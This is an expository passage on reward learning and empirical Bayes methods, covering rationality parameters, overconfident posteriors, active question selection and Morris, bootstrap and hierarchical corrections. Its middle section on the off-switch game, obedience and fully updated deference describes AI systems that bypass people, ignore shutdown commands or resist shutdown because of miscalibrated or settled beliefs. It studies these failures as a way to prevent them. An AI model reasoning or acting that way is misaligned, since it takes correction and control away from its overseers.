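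Known rewards work better when there is less to learn about human error. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues estimate only β in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). They tell a person which rewards to pursue, observe the person's choices, and use the fitted β when learning that person's own preferences. If the person knows that one option is worth 1 more than another and picks it 73% of the time, β must be 1. In simulations with only 20 calibration responses, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one. When the simulated people were very erratic, it worked much better than a default of 1.

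Overestimating β is more harmful than underestimating it. If a person mistakenly picks an answer that is worth 1 less to them, that choice has a probability of 27% under the true rewards at β = 1, but only 0.7% at β = 5. A system that overestimates β therefore treats a slip as strong evidence against the true rewards. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side.

Sometimes a researcher can assume the reward instead of assigning it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of tennis players, who presumably want to win the game when they serve, and explains that fixing this reward lets a researcher infer the players' beliefs from how they serve. The risk with all known-reward tasks is that people may behave differently elsewhere. For example, someone who concentrates during a calibration game may hardly read the answers they compare at home.

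### Adding other kinds of feedback

Combining comparisons with demonstrations or corrections doesn't necessarily help. If each kind of feedback has its own β, doubling every reward and halving every β doesn't change any predictions. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses information about the strength of each preference to get better estimates from limited data, but notes that the method can identify no more about the rewards than the Bradley–Terry model can.

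Feedback helps more when it refers to a fixed scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each answer's reward as a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. Comparisons alone can't determine these, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The paper therefore adds judgements of whether individual answers exceed two fixed thresholds. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer exceeds the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time, its reward has a mean and standard deviation of about 1. This works only if people understand the thresholds in the same way, but the raters in PEBS differed widely in how they used a scale.

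### Estimating rewards and rationality jointly

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, fit a single reward function for everybody and let reliability vary with raters' recorded characteristics, such as age and education. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the question and answer. The rationality of a rater with characteristics x is

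β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x),

where the model estimates the weights γ but fixes the weight on the first term, ψ₀, at 1. Without this fixed term, one could double all the rewards and halve γ without changing any prediction. With it, the rewards and γ have a definite scale and sign.

The choice of fixed term therefore matters. In an analysis of the PRISM ratings, the fixed term is simply the first characteristic in the list. If its real weight were 2, the estimated rewards would all be twice their true size, and if its real weight were negative, they would all have the wrong sign. The model would fit the choices equally well in either case.

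Given that assumption, the method accounts for uncertainty in both the reward weights and the weights γ. It alternates between improving the two estimates, then calculates confidence intervals for the rewards that are wider than they would be if γ were known. This avoids the plug-in mistake of treating a fitted quantity as certain. The convergence proof requires a starting point reasonably close to the true values.

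Liu and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data. Over 2,000 trials, nominal 95% intervals for the model's weights had average coverage of 95.8% with 200 comparisons, 94.8% with 400 and 95.2% with 600. For the rewards of four particular answers, coverage was between 91.7% and 94.3% with 200 comparisons, about 92% with 400, and about 95% with 600. The intervals handled random error well, but the simulation used the same model that the method fits, including the correct fixed term. It therefore didn't test what happens if the assumed form of β(x) is wrong.

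The largest reported weight in the PRISM data was 0.283, for raters aged 55 to 64 (95% interval 0.277 to 0.289). Raters who were unsure whether they had used a language model directly had a weight of −0.079. Liu and colleagues interpret such differences as differences in rationality. But their model gives everyone the same rewards, so a group with unusual tastes will also seem less rational. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they treat 42,306 comparisons as independent when only about 1,500 people made them.

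### What pooling people can and cannot reveal

If everyone shares the same rewards, pooling their comparisons shows how reliable people are relative to one another. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to answer B 73% of the time and another does so 88% of the time. The products of β and the reward gap are then 1 and 2, so the second rater's β is twice the first's. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, prove that this works for any number of raters if their comparisons overlap enough to link all the raters and all the items. The rewards are then determined up to an added constant and a common multiplier, and each β up to the inverse of that multiplier.

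The multiplier can be negative, so pooling doesn't reveal whether most raters are choosing the better option or the worse one. Hosseini and colleagues settle this by starting with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every rater, so that the first update follows the majority. In simulations with three reliable raters and one who tended to prefer the worse option, this found the right direction in all 200 runs. With equal trust but large random starting rewards, the method was right in only 36% of runs. With one reliable rater and three who tended to prefer the worse option, starting at zero led to the wrong direction every time.

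Assuming that everyone shares the same rewards can also make the model misinterpret minority preferences. If most people prefer brief answers and a few really prefer detailed ones, the model can give those few a negative β. It then reverses their choices and counts each one as further evidence that brief answers are better.

When both tastes and reliability differ from person to person, as in the population of careful and careless choosers, pooling can't separate them, but it can still show how each person trades one thing off against another. If carelessness halves a person's apparent taste for both short contracts and low prices, the ratio between the two stays the same. This is why Revelt and Train could estimate what electricity customers would pay for a shorter contract without knowing how carefully the customers had answered. But the ratio is reliable only if the person gives both features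 equal attention. A hurried reader notices the length of an answer immediately and may miss a factual error, so their choices will make them seem to care less about accuracy than they do.

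## What overconfidence does when the system acts and chooses its questions

A posterior that is too narrow does more harm once a system acts on it. An assistant that understates its uncertainty acts when it should ask. If it also chooses its own questions, it may never collect the answers that would reveal the mistake.

### The value of asking first

Suppose an assistant can rearrange someone's calendar or leave it alone. Leaving it alone is worth 0 to the person, and rearranging it is worth U, which may be negative. The assistant's posterior for U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Without asking, it should act if μ is positive, which is worth max(μ, 0) on average. If it asks and the person answers correctly, it acts only when U is positive, which is worth the average of max(U, 0). The difference between the two is the value of asking. For positive μ, it equals the average of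 max(−U, 0), the harm that the answer prevents. Integrating over the normal density gives

value of asking = σ · [φ(z) − zΦ(−z)], where z = |μ|/σ,

φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the cumulative distribution. A smaller σ lowers the value in two ways, because it makes mistakes both smaller and less likely. The table compares a correct posterior, with σ = 1, and one that states half the true standard deviation.

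| Estimated benefit μ | Value of asking, σ = 1 | Value of asking, σ = 0.5 | Factor by which it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.199 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.198 | 0.042 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.0042 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.0085 | 0.0000036 | 2,400 |

Questions also take up the person's time. If each question counts as a loss of 0.05, the calibrated assistant asks whenever its estimate is within 1.26 of zero, while the overconfident one asks only when its estimate is within 0.45 of zero. With an estimate of 1, the overconfident assistant rearranges the calendar without asking. It estimates a 2% chance of doing harm, but the true chance is 16%.

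For the person measured at 2.7 in the ten-person example, asking a question before giving a brief answer is worth 0.0076 under the plug-in posterior, which uses the fitted prior. Averaging over the three possible values of A gives 0.0121, which is 59% more. Most of that value comes from the possibility that A is only 0.25, which has a probability of 30% but would put the person's taste close to zero, where a mistake is most likely.

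### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used a calculation of this kind to study whether an AI system would let people switch it off. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to either permit the action or switch the robot off. Acting at once bypasses the person, much as disabling the off switch would. The robot's only goal is to benefit the person, but it is unsure what the person wants.

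If the person always decides correctly, the robot's incentive to wait equals the value of asking. This incentive is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both benefit and harm, even if its prior is wrong. But its size depends on the robot's stated uncertainty, and when it is small, modest human error or a modest downside to waiting can outweigh it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of normal beliefs and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

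To include error, let the person permit the action with probability p(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−βU)), the Bradley–Terry formula with a rationality parameter. The incentive to wait becomes

σ² · E[dp/dU] − |μ| · P(the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term is the robot's expected gain from consulting someone whose decisions depend on U, and the second is the loss it would expect if the person overruled it at random. With μ = 1 and β = 3, the person permits an action worth 1 about 95% of the time. The incentive to wait is then 0.042 under the correct σ of 1. If the robot assumes a σ of 0.5, the incentive is −0.043, and by its own calculation it should bypass the person.

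A robot that is certain of the person's preferences should wait only if the person never makes mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends this to a robot that learns from stated preferences. It proves that if the person's rationality is limited, the robot stays under supervision only if it models its uncertainty about what the person wants. This condition is not sufficient, since the robot with a σ of 0.5 was uncertain too. The paper also shows that forcing people to choose between options they can't compare makes them look irrational, because they may choose differently the next time. A system that fits β to such choices would then have less reason to consult them.

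Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a designer who knows from market research how the value of an action varies across customers. The robot combines this population prior with a noisy signal from its own customer. The robot was most useful when its stated variance equalled that of the correct posterior. A larger variance gave it more incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves open whether developers could design priors that favour deferring to people. The market-research example suggests that such priors would make the system less useful.

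### Disobeying on the basis of a wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in each round and can follow it or do something else. If the robot has the correct posterior, choosing the action with the highest posterior mean earns at least as much on average as always obeying, because obeying is one of the robot's options and it picks the best option given what it knows. This guarantee depends on the prior being right, but a robot with a wrong prior can apply the same argument to its own beliefs and will also expect to gain by disobeying.

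In simulations with ten relevant features, a robot whose model lacked some of them obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features was more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. Leaving out a feature has the same effect as a collapsed prior, which fixes the variance of the taste for that feature at zero.

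If a robot uses maximum likelihood without a prior, a wrong rationality parameter β only rescales the estimated rewards, so the robot's choice stays the same. With a prior, β also determines how much weight the person's orders get. In the ten-person model, assuming a noise variance of 4 instead of 1 cuts the weight on a person's own data from 0.5 to 0.2. Milli and colleagues take this sensitivity to β as a reason to prefer maximum likelihood. A robot that uses maximum likelihood also follows a person's first order at least as often as a robot that uses any other estimate. But maximum likelihood gives no posterior, so the robot can't use it to judge when a question is worth asking.

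They also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and records how often an estimate based on a single order would have led it to do what the person ordered. If this happens too rarely, the model probably lacks features, and the robot keeps obeying. The check improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were missing.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how such a check can fail. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the framework behind the off-switch game, a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. Suppose the system treats a good action and a bad one as the same. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the check, and then performs the bad action every time.

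Carey's main example is a programming error. An action is worth 2 to half of people and −50 to the other half, while a safe alternative is worth 1 to everybody. In 10% of systems, a reversed sign turns the −50 into 54. These systems take the action whatever the person orders, and they ignore a shutdown command because they calculate that continuing will do more good. They lose 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the system can ever gain. A system hard-coded to obey the shutdown command has an expected value of 0.9, unless it can find a way around the button. Carey notes that a wrong prior could easily produce the same failure, and argues for a small shutdown module that developers can verify separately, so that it works even when the prior is wrong.

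### When the system has finished updating

The incentive to wait comes from uncertainty, which learning reduces. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, argues that this undermines the whole approach. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two sets of human preferences are equally likely. A compromise by the AI system would be worth 5 under either, while people who know their own preferences could achieve 7 without it. The system should therefore let them shut it down. But if it could avoid shutdown, study people until it knew which set was correct, and then achieve 10, it would prefer to do that. After learning everything it can, the system has no further reason to defer, and a system that foresees this may resist shutdown before then.

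Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve doesn't give a system a reason to ask questions either. The system may never be able to separate someone's reward gap from their β, but if no answer would change its action, asking has no value, however large σ is. Arbital concludes that the system then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, as if it had a fixed goal.

One reply is that a system that has correctly learned what people want can safely act on it. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a forum post with a commentary by one of its contributors, accepts this but warns of the danger of a wrong model. For example, a system convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream will treat a request for chocolate as a mistake. Arbital similarly says that a prior that reliably led to the right values would largely solve the problem, but adds that as of 2017 nobody had proposed one that survived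 criticism. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone can specify a good enough prior.

Another reply is that real systems are far from having learned everything, especially with only three answers per person. This is less reassuring if their posteriors are too narrow, because an overconfident system acts as if it had finished updating long before it has. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that even an uncertain system might not defer, because it may not value learning or may not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

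*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* also examines repeated decisions. If a person tells the system to shut down after its first proposal in a game of 100 rounds, the system learns that the proposal was bad. But it has 99 rounds left to try something else, so it stays on. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this problem in the model. When asking a question carries a penalty, the best system sometimes acts without asking. The commentary describes this as desirable in an assistant, since few people want to approve every small action, but only if the system's uncertainty is calibrated.

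### Choosing the best of many options

A system that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overestimated, because upward errors help put an option at the top. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose an assistant scores 100 answers whose true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise in the scores also has variance 1. The highest score averages 3.55, but that answer's true value averages only 1.77.

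A correct posterior needs no further adjustment for this. It halves every score, so its estimate for the top answer also averages 1.77. Selecting the top answer doesn't bias its estimate, because the selection depends only on the data and a posterior mean is right on average across all answers with the same data.

With a wrongly fitted prior, the curse returns. If the system sets A to 4 instead of 1, it multiplies the scores by 0.8 and values the top answer at 2.84 on average, an overestimate of 1.06. With 1,000 answers, the overestimate grows to 1.38. The wrong prior also reduces the value the system assigns to asking about the top answer roughly sevenfold, because the estimate is now further from zero, which outweighs the larger standard deviation.

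This error doesn't change which answer ranks highest if all the scores are equally noisy, but it can if some are noisier than others. Suppose one answer scores 1.5 with a noise variance of 0.1 and another scores 6 with a noise variance of 9. The correct prior gives estimates of 1.36 and 0.60, so the system should pick the first. Setting A to 4 gives 1.46 and 1.85, so it picks the second.

A prior with the right variance but the wrong shape can also fail, because the top options come from the tail of the distribution. If every true value is either −1 or 1, the variance is 1, and the highest of 100 scores averages about 3.25. With a normal prior, the estimate for that option is about 1.6, even though no option is worth more than 1.

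### Choosing the next question

Active learning means that the system chooses its own questions, usually those it expects to learn most from. A common rule maximises the expected information gain:

uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the reward function were known.

Suppose the system gives each of two questions a 50% chance of a yes. For the first, half of the plausible reward functions predict yes with 95% probability and the other half with 5%. For the second, all of them predict yes with 50% probability. The answer to the first question gives 0.71 bits of information about the reward function. The answer to the second gives none, because it is equally likely under every reward function.

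The rule also assigns no value to a question when all the plausible reward functions predict the same answer with high confidence, even if that answer is wrong. If the posterior is too narrow but still leaves some doubt, the system may ask the question, but later than it should. Suppose the stated standard deviation is 0.2 for a taste for brevity and 0.5 for a taste for formality, and each answer is a measurement with noise variance 1. A system that always asks about the taste it is less sure of will ask 21 questions about formality before it is equally sure of both. If the true standard deviation for brevity is 1, a single question about it, combined with the right prior, would reduce the expected squared error by 0.50, compared with 0.21 for all 21 questions about formality.

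Choosing questions in this way doesn't in itself bias a Bayesian posterior. With q_t for the question at step t, y_t for the answer and θ for the person's tastes, the probability of the whole record is

Π_t p(q_t | earlier questions and answers) · p(y_t | q_t, θ).

The first factor doesn't contain θ or the hyperparameters, so it cancels from the posterior. A full Bayesian analysis can therefore ignore how the system chose the questions if the model is right and includes all the data used to choose them. It still can't supply answers to questions the system never asked.

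Simpler ways of fitting a prior don't have this protection. Suppose everyone's taste is 0, and the system asks a second question only when the first measurement is positive. Only high first measurements then get averaged with a second one. A developer who averages each person's answers and then averages across people gets a group mean of −0.2, however many people take part. Marginal likelihood gives more weight to people with two answers, and its estimate approaches the correct mean of 0 as more people take part.

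### Missing answers and changing tastes

The cancellation fails if the chance of getting an answer depends on the person's taste. Suppose tastes for brevity have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The assistant gives brief answers by default, and people who prefer detail are half as likely as others to leave a rating. The average taste among those who respond is then 0.27. If the developer refits the prior to their ratings and the assistant becomes briefer, still more people who prefer detail may stop responding. More ratings of the same kind won't correct the error. The developer needs a model of who responds, but can't check that model from the ratings alone.

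An assistant may also change what people want. Suppose everyone's taste moves a tenth of the way toward the group mean each week because the assistant's default answers suit the average user. After ten weeks, the variance of tastes has fallen from 1 to 0.12. A developer who refits the prior to new answers will correctly find that people now differ little, but a model that assumes fixed tastes will imply that they never differed much. The refitted prior then shrinks people's estimates more strongly, so the assistant adapts less to each person. Tests on new choices wouldn't reveal that tastes had narrowed, because the model describes present tastes well.

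### Calibration in active reward learning

Active learning methods for reward models depend on a posterior over neural network weights, which they can only approximate. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) calculates uncertainty only for the last layer of the reward model, about 512 weights in its language model test, and treats the rest of the network as known. The paper notes that an older method, which chooses the comparisons on which several networks disagree most, made performance worse in some tasks. Its own rule mixes uncertain comparisons with comparisons between strong candidates. An equal mixture needed the fewest questions in a small optimisation problem, which is a measure of efficiency rather than calibration.

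Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, do test calibration. They compare five ways of approximating the posterior on 12 datasets, mostly of simulated robot movements, with 60 questions per run and answers generated from known rewards. Their own method, PreferenceEKF, restricts the network's weights to a 200-dimensional subspace and updates a normal distribution over that subspace after each answer. In the main experiments, it fits the subspace to only eight initial labelled comparisons. Weight settings outside the subspace have zero prior probability, so the method can't express uncertainty about them.

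On one walking task, repeated three times, PreferenceEKF had the lowest expected calibration error of the five methods. It came second on the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, behind an ensemble of five networks that chose its own questions. Across all 12 datasets, PreferenceEKF and a method that samples the weights of the network's last layer were the best calibrated. These results measure average calibration over test comparisons, so the system could still have been confident but wrong in some region and stopped asking about it.

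All five methods learned at least as well from questions chosen by information gain as from random ones. Two other rules choose the comparisons that the sampled models disagree about most, or those whose answers are hardest to predict. With either rule, the two most accurate methods learned no better than they did from random questions. When the answers came from real crowd workers, none of the methods predicted choices well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences, which methods designed to learn one person's reward function can't represent.

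## Corrections that count the uncertainty in the prior

A system that fits its prior to ten people can use the same ten people to estimate how imprecise that fit is. Several methods do this and widen each person's posterior without discarding any data. They all add the variance that a plug-in posterior leaves out, which is how much the estimate for a person varies across plausible hyperparameters.

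### Morris's correction

Take a person measured at z, with a known group mean of 0 and a noise variance of 1. The plug-in posterior has variance B, where B = 1 − (N − 2)/S is the estimated weight on the person's own data. Morris's correction replaces this variance with

B + (2 / (N − 2)) · [z(1 − B)]².

This formula gave the wider interval for the eleventh user. Its second term accounts for uncertainty in the amount of shrinkage. The estimate Bz is z(1 − B) away from the measurement z, and the fraction 1 − B is estimated as (N − 2)/S. Because S sums the squares of only N measurements, the variance of that fraction is roughly 2/(N − 2) times its square. Any error in the fraction shifts the person's estimate by z times as much, so the variance it adds grows with z².

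Large corrections therefore go to people measured far from the group mean. Someone measured exactly at the mean gets the same estimate whatever the weight is, so uncertainty about the weight doesn't matter. For someone measured three noise standard deviations from the mean, a weight of 0.21 puts the estimate 0.63 standard deviations away, and a weight of 0.40 puts it 1.20 away. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* sets an exercise with N = 17 and B = 0.21, which suit the baseball data. The table shows the factor by which the interval grows in that case and in larger groups with the same weight.

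| Measurement z | 17 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.24 | 1.03 |

With 17 people and z = 3, the corrected 95% interval extends 1.92 on each side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for a raw measurement. Using the group's data therefore improves the estimate for this person but barely reduces its uncertainty.

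*Interval estimation for empirical Bayes generalizations of Stein's estimator* (Morris, 1977) derived the first version of these intervals from an uninformative prior. The version Morris published in 1983 also allows for an estimated group mean. For the person at 2.7 in the ten-person example, it gives an estimate of 1.76 with a standard deviation of 0.97. It also keeps the weight on a person's own data above zero. With ten people and a fitted mean, the weight is at least 0.22 and the standard deviation at least 0.55, even when the fitted variance of tastes is zero and the plug-in interval has no width.

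Morris reports mathematical and numerical evidence, but no formal proof, that the intervals reach their stated coverage for any true variance, and adds that any shortfall would be negligible. When people hardly differ, the intervals are too wide and cover more than they should. In the baseball data, the corrected 95% intervals contained the later averages of all 18 players, while the raw intervals, which ignore the group, contained 17. Eighteen players are too few to distinguish 95% coverage from 99%, but even with the correction, the intervals were 37% shorter than the raw ones.

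The same paper uses corrected variances to estimate the probability that Ty Cobb was ever truly a .400 hitter. Cobb batted .420 in 1911, his best season. Shrinking his batting averages from all 24 seasons toward a smooth career curve lowers the 1911 figure to .392, with a 34% chance that his true ability that year was at least .400. Combining the seasons gives an 88% chance that he was a true .400 hitter in at least one of them. That calculation treats the seasons as independent, although all 24 estimates depend on the same fitted curve and variance.

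### Refitting the prior to simulated data

Morris's formula applies to a normal prior. The bootstrap that Laird and Louis proposed in 1987 replaces the algebra with simulation, so it can handle other priors too:

1. Fit the prior to the real data.
2. Draw a new set of people from the fitted prior and simulate a measurement for each.
3. Fit the prior again, this time to the simulated measurements.
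4. Use the refitted prior and a person's real data to calculate a posterior for that person.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the posteriors.

The refitted priors differ from each other about as much as the original fit might differ from the truth, so the average posterior includes that uncertainty. *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes* (Efron, 2019) describes a variant that averages the refitted priors first and then updates the average on the person's data. This gives more weight to the refits under which the person's measurement was likely. With 20 people, a weight of one half and a measurement of 3, the bootstrap widens the interval by 27% and Morris's formula by 22%.

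Efron also tries the method on a more flexible prior, a smooth curve with five adjustable numbers, when the true values come from a skewed distribution. Averaging made the prior 55% wider with 15 people, 27% wider with 50, 11% wider with 100 and no wider with 800. But even with 50 people, the corrected posterior was only modestly closer to the true posterior than the uncorrected one.

In the ten-person example, marginal likelihood tends to underestimate A because the group is small, so the original fit of A = 1 was already likely to be too low, and the bootstrap adds the same bias a second time. It simulates groups from a normal distribution with A = 1, for which the correct weight is 0.5, but the refitted weights average only 0.42. Averaging the posteriors therefore lowers the estimate for the person measured at 2.7 from 1.35 to 1.13, while raising the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.90.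 For someone measured at 0.3, the standard deviation falls from 0.71 to 0.65.

A collapsed prior is harder to correct. If the fitted variance is zero, every simulated group consists of identical people, and 56% of the refits give zero again. The average posterior then has a standard deviation of 0.33 for a person at the group mean, but it should be 0.58 if the true variance A is 0.5.

Efron calls the simulated coverage results in Laird and Louis's paper favorable, but notes that Carlin and Gelfand criticised the method and proposed a more accurate but more complicated one.

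### Adjusting the stated level

Carlin and Gelfand adjust the interval to give it the coverage it should have. They also treat the fitted model as true and simulate from it, but they use the simulations to find how often a plug-in interval at a given nominal level contains the simulated taste. If nominal 95% intervals contain it 88% of the time and nominal 98.5% intervals contain it 95% of the time, the system should calculate a 98.5% interval and report it as a 95% interval. This gives the right coverage under the fitted model, but the real coverage will be slightly off because the fitted hyperparameters are not the true ones.

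This adjustment can't correct the intervals when the estimate of A is zero, because they then have no width and miss the true values whatever their stated level. With ten people and A = 1, this happens in 11% of simulated groups, so average coverage can't exceed 89%. The adjustment has to start from an estimate of A that stays above zero.

In small-area estimation, *A second-order efficient empirical Bayes confidence interval* changes the likelihood used to fit the prior variance so that a simple interval becomes second-order correct, meaning its coverage error shrinks faster than the plug-in interval's 1/N. According to the paper, the parametric bootstrap interval is also second-order correct. The improvement matters most when there are only a few dozen areas or people.

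### Averaging over a hyperprior

Hierarchical Bayes, the remedy that Deely and Lindley proposed, keeps every plausible value of A instead of correcting a single fit. If the group mean is known to be 0, the posterior for a person measured at z has

mean = E[B] · z and variance = E[B] + z² · Var(B),

where the averages run over the posterior distribution of the weight B. The variance has the same two parts as Morris's. In fact, Morris's correction is almost a hierarchical calculation. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* notes that it follows exactly from a hyperprior that makes A + 1, the total variance of a measurement, equally likely to take any positive value. This hyperprior is impossible, because a total variance below 1 would require a negative variance of tastes. In the ten-person example, the impossible values get about 1% of the posterior probability.

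Removing them leaves a flat hyperprior on A from zero upward. This implies a distribution for the tastes themselves that statisticians call Stein's harmonic prior. In *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, Morris and Lysy (2012) recommend it partly because its estimates keep the James–Stein guarantee when everyone's data are equally noisy. For the ten people, it gives an average weight of 0.61. The person at 2.7 has an estimate of 1.64 and a standard deviation of 0.93, close to the 1.62 and 0.94 from Morris's correction.

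Hierarchical Bayes also avoids a variance of exactly zero. The likelihood may be highest at A = 0, but it is nearly as high at values slightly above zero, and hierarchical Bayes averages over all of them. If the squared measurements of the ten people had added up to 8 instead of 20, everyone's plug-in estimate would be 0, with a standard deviation of 0. With the flat hyperprior, someone measured at 1.5 would have an estimate of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.67. Morris and Lysy say the plug-in version grossly overstates certainty in such cases.

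Their example with real data resembles this situation. It uses success rates for heart bypass surgery at ten New York hospitals in 1992, scaled so that the statewide average is near 0 and the noise variance is about 1. The squared rates add up to 11.62, so marginal likelihood sets A to only 0.16. The hospital with the lowest measurement, −2.15, then gets a plug-in estimate of −0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.37. The flat hyperprior gives −0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.81. A health official who relied on the plug-in interval would conclude that this hospital was at most about one unit below average, but the hierarchical interval extends to −2.5.

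Morris and Lysy report coverage rates for these intervals in groups of 4, 10 and 20, taken from a paper by Morris and Tang. The nominal 95% intervals covered the true value at least 94.5% of the time, whatever the true A, and more often when people hardly differed. In the earlier table, plug-in intervals with ten people covered it between 50% and 79% of the time. The corrected intervals also held up in a simulation based on all 31 hospitals in the data, whose caseloads ranged from 67 to 1,340 patients. This is encouraging for preference data, where some users supply far more answers than others, though there is no proof that the coverage holds when people supply unequal amounts of data.

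The small shortfall arises because these intervals are symmetric. For someone at 2.7, a large A would raise the estimate and a small A would lower it, and the two effects don't cancel out. A system that simulates the full posterior can report that posterior's percentiles instead.

### How much the hyperprior matters

A hyperprior can be flat on the variance A, the standard deviation √A, or the weight B, but on only one of them at a time. The next table shows the average weight on a person's own data under each choice, for groups with an average squared measurement of 2.

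| Hyperprior flat on | 4 people | 10 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, A | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Standard deviation, √A | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight, B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The choice of hyperprior hardly matters with a hundred people, but it largely determines the answer with four. With only one or two people, a hyperprior that is flat on A doesn't produce a proper posterior, because too much probability remains on very large variances.

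Here are the results for the original ten people, with the group mean known to be 0.

| Method | Estimate for the person at 2.7 | Standard deviation | Standard deviation for the person at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 1.35 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Morris's correction | 1.62 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Bootstrap, averaging posteriors | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Hierarchical, flat on A | 1.64 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Hierarchical, flat on √A | 1.35 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
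| Hierarchical, flat on B | 1.19 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The methods' estimates differ by up to half a unit, but all of them give the person at 2.7 a standard deviation larger than 0.71. The hyperprior that is flat on √A isolates the effect of the correction, because it gives the same estimates as the plug-in posterior and the same uncertainty for a typical person, and widens the posterior only for unusual people.

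A density proportional to 1/A is a popular but mistaken choice of hyperprior. It looks vague because it is flat on the logarithm of A, and it is standard for other kinds of variance, but it puts infinite probability near A = 0, where the likelihood is not zero. Morris and Lysy point out that the posterior then shrinks everybody completely to the group mean, however different their measurements are. Cutting the hyperprior off just above zero doesn't solve the problem, because the cutoff then determines the answer. For the person at 2.7, the estimate is 0.84 with a cutoff at a thousandth, 0.59 at a millionth, and 0.37 at a trillionth.

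### When the plug-in and hierarchical posteriors agree

If tastes vary, the two posteriors converge as more people take part, because the data leave less doubt about A. If everyone has the same taste, they converge more slowly. The average squared measurement then falls below the noise variance in about half of all groups, however large, and marginal likelihood sets A to zero in each of them. For a thousand people whose average squared measurement exactly equals the noise variance, the plug-in posterior assigns everyone the same taste with certainty, while the flat hyperprior on A gives a typical person a standard deviation of about 0.19.

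*Empirical Bayes methods in classical and Bayesian inference* (Petrone, Rizzelli and colleagues, 2014) discusses what happens as data about a single unknown quantity accumulate, as when one person gives more answers. The hyperparameters that maximize marginal likelihood approach those whose prior gives the true value the highest density. If that density is finite, the plug-in posterior converges with the posterior from any smooth prior. If it is infinite, because the prior can shrink to a single point at the true value, the two posteriors may never agree.

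When a normal prior has a fixed mean and a fitted variance, the fitted variance can be zero, which leaves the plug-in posterior with no width. If the person's taste equals the prior mean, this happens 68% of the time no matter how many answers the person gives. If the taste differs from the prior mean, the fitted variance stays above zero once there are enough answers. When the method fits the mean as well, the prior always collapses to a point, as in the earlier example with a single measurement. Petrone and colleagues advise against combining marginal likelihood with priors of this kind.

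They compared the two posteriors in simulations with limited data. The true value was 2, the prior was normal around 0, and 20 observations averaged 1.835. The plug-in estimate was 1.809. Hierarchical estimates ranged from 1.683 to 1.821, depending on where the hyperprior for the prior variance was centered. The closest to the plug-in estimate was 1.805, from a hyperprior centered on 4, the variance that gives the true value its highest density. The plug-in posterior thus resembles the posterior of somebody who knew roughly what the answer would be, which makes the estimate look good but is also a reason to doubt the posterior's apparent certainty.

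The simulations also show that one person's data reveal little about a population. When the expected variance was 10 under the hyperprior, it was still 8.9 under the posterior after 20 observations and 9.1 after 50. All the observations concern a single draw from the prior, so more of them improve the estimate of that draw without showing how widely other draws would vary.

Even when the plug-in and hierarchical estimates agree, the plug-in posterior can leave out important uncertainty about the prior. Efron (2013), in *Frequentist accuracy of Bayesian estimates*, compares the two methods on 6,033 genes from a prostate cancer study that measured how each gene differed between patients and healthy men. For a gene measured at 4, the hierarchical estimate of the true difference was 3.04 and the plug-in estimate was 3.02. At −4, both were −2.22. But uncertainty about the prior gave the estimate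 at −4 a standard deviation of 0.76, compared with 0.03 for a gene measured at 0. Few genes had measurements near −4, so there was little data to estimate the prior there. Even with thousands of users, a reward model's prior could be similarly uncertain for the rarest tastes.

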